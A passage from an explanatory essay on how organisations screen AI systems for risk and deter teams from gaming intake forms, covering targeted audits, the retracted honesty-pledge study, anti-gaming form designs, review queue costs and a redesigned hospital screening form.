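An organisation can combine random and targeted checks. Suppose it has reasons to suspect 80 of the 880 systems, perhaps because their forms disagree with the access logs, and that 30 of the 70 missed cases are among them. It divides its 44 checks equally:

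| | Suspicious systems | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Systems on the light route | 80 | 800 |
| Missed cases | 30 | 40 |
| Random checks | 22 | 22 |
| Missed cases found, on average | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| Systems that each check represents | 3.6 | 36 |

The checks now find about nine missed cases instead of 3.5. The organisation still gets an unbiased estimate of the total by multiplying the number of missed cases found in each group by the number of systems each check represents. But the estimate for the 800 other systems depends on just 22 checks, so the organisation shouldn't use nearly all its checks on the suspicious systems.

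### Honesty pledges

In 2012, five researchers led by Lisa Shu reported that people gave more honest answers when they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. Governments were interested because moving a signature line costs almost nothing. In the largest of the paper's three studies, which used forms from a US car insurer, customers who signed at the top reported driving 10.3% more. This looked like greater honesty because drivers had a reason to understate their mileage.

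All five researchers later co-wrote *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), which reports six new studies with 5,794 participants. The position of the signature made no detectable difference in any of them, so the original finding did not replicate. One of the studies repeated an original laboratory experiment, in which people reported their own scores on a puzzle task for money, with 1,235 participants instead of 101. The researchers also noticed that in the insurer's data, the two groups' odometer readings had differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed the form.

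In August 2021, Data Colada, a blog on research methods, published strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. The distances driven were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 miles and then stopped, whereas real drivers cluster around moderate distances. Customers had often rounded their earlier odometer readings to the nearest hundred or thousand, but their readings in the experiment showed no rounding. Nobody could tell from the data who was responsible. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month.

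The failed replication compared two positions for a signature, so it doesn't show that pledges are useless. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who played an online tax game for real money. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. According to *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, an earlier version of the paper, the best oath nearly halved evasion, but experts did not predict which would work best.

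An organisation that wants a pledge on its intake form should therefore test several wordings. It shouldn't expect the same gain, because a product team may have months of work at stake, far more than a player in an online game. A specific pledge may be more useful as evidence. If a manager signs a statement that "I have asked the engineers which data the system reads", an investigator can later tell an honest mistake from a lie more easily.

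### Designs that rest on argument or practice

Few of the other proposed designs have been tested in the field. Each makes some kind of gaming harder, but also has a drawback and gives teams something new to exploit.

| Design | Gaming it makes harder | Cost | New weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review by default, unless the team attaches evidence of low risk | Unsupported claims | Paperwork for harmless systems | Teams produce documents that only look convincing |
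| "Unknown" scored as high risk | Avoiding a test so as not to learn the result | More referrals early in a project | Teams guess instead of admitting doubt |
| Questions about facts, not risk | Slanted wording | Experts must write and update the questions | A new danger may not fit any question |
| Duties that rise in steps | Shading a score to get just below the cutoff | More rules to administer | Teams have several cutoffs to aim at |
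| Answers from someone outside the launch team | False answers and slanted wording | Time to learn about the system | The outsider relies on what the team explains |
| A log of changed answers | Trying answers until the score drops | Reviewers' time | Teams rehearse on a copy of the form |
| A public register of light-route decisions | Relabelling | Work on each entry, and some loss of secrecy | Teams write vague entries |
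| New screening after changes | Outgrown pilots and disguised updates | Repeated forms | Teams make many small changes |
| Amnesty for late correction | Keeping quiet about an answer that proved false | Some offenders escape punishment | Teams misreport first and confess only if an audit looks likely |
| A faster full review | All six forms, because there is less to gain | More reviewers | Reviewers cut corners |

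When the evidence is thin, review by default requires the team to show why its system doesn't need a closer look, whereas an ordinary screen requires a reviewer to find a reason to worry. OpenAI did something similar when it applied stricter safeguards to Astra before it was sure they were necessary. An organisation using this approach has to specify what counts as evidence, such as a test result with a date, the version tested and the name of the person who ran it. Otherwise a polished paragraph may satisfy the reviewer, as it did the AI checker in the NeurIPS experiment.

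Scoring "unknown" as high risk reverses Canada's instruction to choose the lowest score. It works only if teams must also name a source for a "no". Otherwise, they will answer "no" rather than admit doubt and go to review. Teams could also get ten working days to replace an "unknown" with a fact, so that doubt early in a project doesn't automatically delay them by eight weeks.

Lengthening reviews in steps and making them faster both reduce what a team gains from a false answer. Suppose a score above 40 brings an eight-week review. At 5% detection, deterring a team that scores 41 from taking off a point requires a total loss of 160 weeks if it is caught. If each ten points above 40 adds two weeks of review instead, the team saves only two weeks, so a loss of 40 weeks is enough. Cutting the eight-week review to three would lower the figure to 60 weeks and would also help honest teams. Steps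 do little to deter a team willing to take 40 points off its score, because it can still save the full eight weeks.

It helps if the person who fills in the form has no stake in the launch date. That person still depends on the developers for information, but can ask for documents and note any refusal. The developers should be able to add comments, because an outsider may misunderstand the system and overstate its risk.

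A log of changed answers can mislead reviewers because teams may change an answer when the design changes, when they find a mistake, or when they want a lower score. If the team records a short reason for each change, a reviewer can check it against the code. For example, if the answer about human approval went from "no" to "yes" on a day when nobody changed the software, the reviewer can ask the team why.

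The EU will require providers to register systems that they have exempted by their own assessment, and a company could keep a similar internal register open to all staff. A nurse or a sales representative may know that a "typing aid" does more than help with typing. Each entry should state the facts used to justify the exemption, because colleagues can't dispute the decision without them.

New screening can start automatically when a system's user count doubles or it gains access to another database. To catch a series of small changes, the organisation should compare each version with the last fully reviewed one, as Anthropic's 2024 rule required.

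An amnesty lets a team that discovers its answer was wrong correct the form and go through the review it should have had, without further penalty. Otherwise, the team may stay silent for fear of punishment, even if the mistake was honest. The offer has to end for a system once the organisation selects it for audit, or every team could wait to see whether it had been picked before correcting its form.

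### The case against heavier screens

Most of these measures add work, and a more demanding screening process can end up reviewing fewer dangerous systems. Delay can also do harm, because a hospital that waits eight weeks for a tool that spots drug interactions goes without its warnings in the meantime.

Whether more review is worth its cost depends on how common missed cases are. Suppose a full review costs $50,000 and prevents a $1 million loss if the system is high-risk. Reviewing a group of systems then pays if more than 5% of them are high-risk. In the audit example, 8% of the systems on the light route were high-risk when teams shaded their answers, so reviewing all of them would have paid. With honest answers the figure was 1.2%, and reviewing them all would have wasted most of the money. Real losses are much harder to price, but the comparison shows why an organisation should estimate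 its missed-case rate before it tightens its screen.

Reviewers can also become overloaded quite suddenly. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random, the reviewers handle one at a time, and the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(capacity − arrivals). A team that can complete four reviews a week would perform as follows:

| New cases per week | Average time to complete a case |
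|---|---|
| 3 | 1 week |
| 3.6 | 2.5 weeks |
| 3.9 | 10 weeks |

A 30% increase in referrals therefore makes the process ten times slower. If an organisation tightens its screen without hiring more reviewers, the longer delays give teams more reason to slant their answers, and tired reviewers may start approving cases they have barely read.

Teams may also stop submitting systems if the screen becomes stricter. Suppose a company has 100 high-risk systems, and its current screen catches 60% of those submitted, while a stricter one would catch 90%. If teams still submit every system, the stricter screen catches 90 instead of 60, but if they withhold 40, it catches only 54. The stricter screen is an improvement only if teams still submit more than two-thirds of the high-risk systems.

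The evidence from Gujarat on whether plants avoid audits is mixed. About 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year. Some had closed or believed they weren't eligible, but Duflo and colleagues suspect that under the old system, especially dirty plants were staying away. Submission rates were about the same under the stricter system, though, so better checking did not drive plants away in those two years. The regulator could legally close a plant that failed to submit, whereas few companies threaten anything comparable over a missing AI form.

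These objections apply less to comparing forms with existing records, which adds little delay for honest teams, and to speeding up the review, which reduces delay. A company with few reviewers could start with those two measures and a small random audit, then use the audit results to decide whether it needs a stricter screen.

### One screen redesigned question by question

The invented hospital in the opening section calls its software for ranking emergency patients "a dashboard for staff". Suppose the emergency department fills in the hospital's seven-question form itself. It answers that the dashboard displays information, is unlikely to cause serious harm, uses only data the hospital already has, leaves decisions to nurses, and is a standalone pilot based on existing software. These answers put the system on the light route.

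A redesigned form could replace each question with one that somebody else can check:

| Old question | New question | Record to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system for? | Which decisions on this list can its output affect? | The screens that staff see |
| How likely is serious harm? | How often was it wrong in tests, for which patients, and who ran the tests? | The test files |
| Does it use sensitive data? | Which databases does it read? | Data permissions |
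| Does a person make the final decision? | How often do staff change its output, and how long do they take? | Access logs |
| Is it a pilot? | When will access end, and how many people can use it until then? | Account settings that enforce both limits |
| Is it a minor update? | What has changed since the last full review? | The code repository |
| Is it a standalone tool? | Which systems supply its input or receive its output? | Data transfer logs |

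The first question now has a list that includes "the order in which patients receive treatment". Even if the department calls the software a dashboard, the department has to tick that box because the screen shows patients in ranked order.

Answering the second question no longer requires a prediction. If nobody has tested the software on children, the answer for children is "unknown", which counts as high risk until someone does.

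For the third, the hospital's data office fills in the list of databases from its own permissions. The department can explain why the software needs each database but can't remove any from the list.

The fourth question can't be answered before launch, because staff haven't used the software yet. The department describes the planned procedure, and the hospital checks the logs after a month. If nurses changed 20 of 6,000 rankings, the software may be excellent, or the nurses may be accepting whatever it shows them. The hospital could find out by running a training exercise in which the software shows invented patients, some deliberately ranked in the wrong place.

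An end date makes the fifth answer harder to abuse. When the date arrives, the accounts stop working unless the department submits a new form, so a pilot can't quietly become permanent.

The last two questions deal with disguised updates and splitting. The code shows that the software began as a tool for displaying waiting times and only later started producing rankings. The transfer logs show that it sends its rankings to a second program, which assigns beds and has its own form. A reviewer can now examine both programs together.

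The hospital also changes who answers and what follows. An information officer from outside the emergency department completes the form, and a fixed rule determines the route:

| Facts on the form | Route |
|---|---|
| The output can affect a listed decision, or that answer is unknown | Full review |
| It can't, but the system reads patient records, or that answer is unknown | One-week privacy and security check |
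| Neither applies | Light route, with a 5% chance of a random audit |

The first answer alone sends the ranking software to full review. A tool that translates the canteen menu affects no listed decision and reads no patient records, so it takes the light route after a few minutes.

A program that summarises nurses' notes at the end of a shift is harder to classify. It doesn't rank patients or recommend treatment, but a summary that omits an allergy could lead staff to give the wrong drug. The hospital could count a system as affecting treatment whenever staff read its output before treating a patient, though this would send some harmless note-taking tools to full review. If most of those tools pass without changes, the hospital could move them to the one-week check and include some in its random audits.
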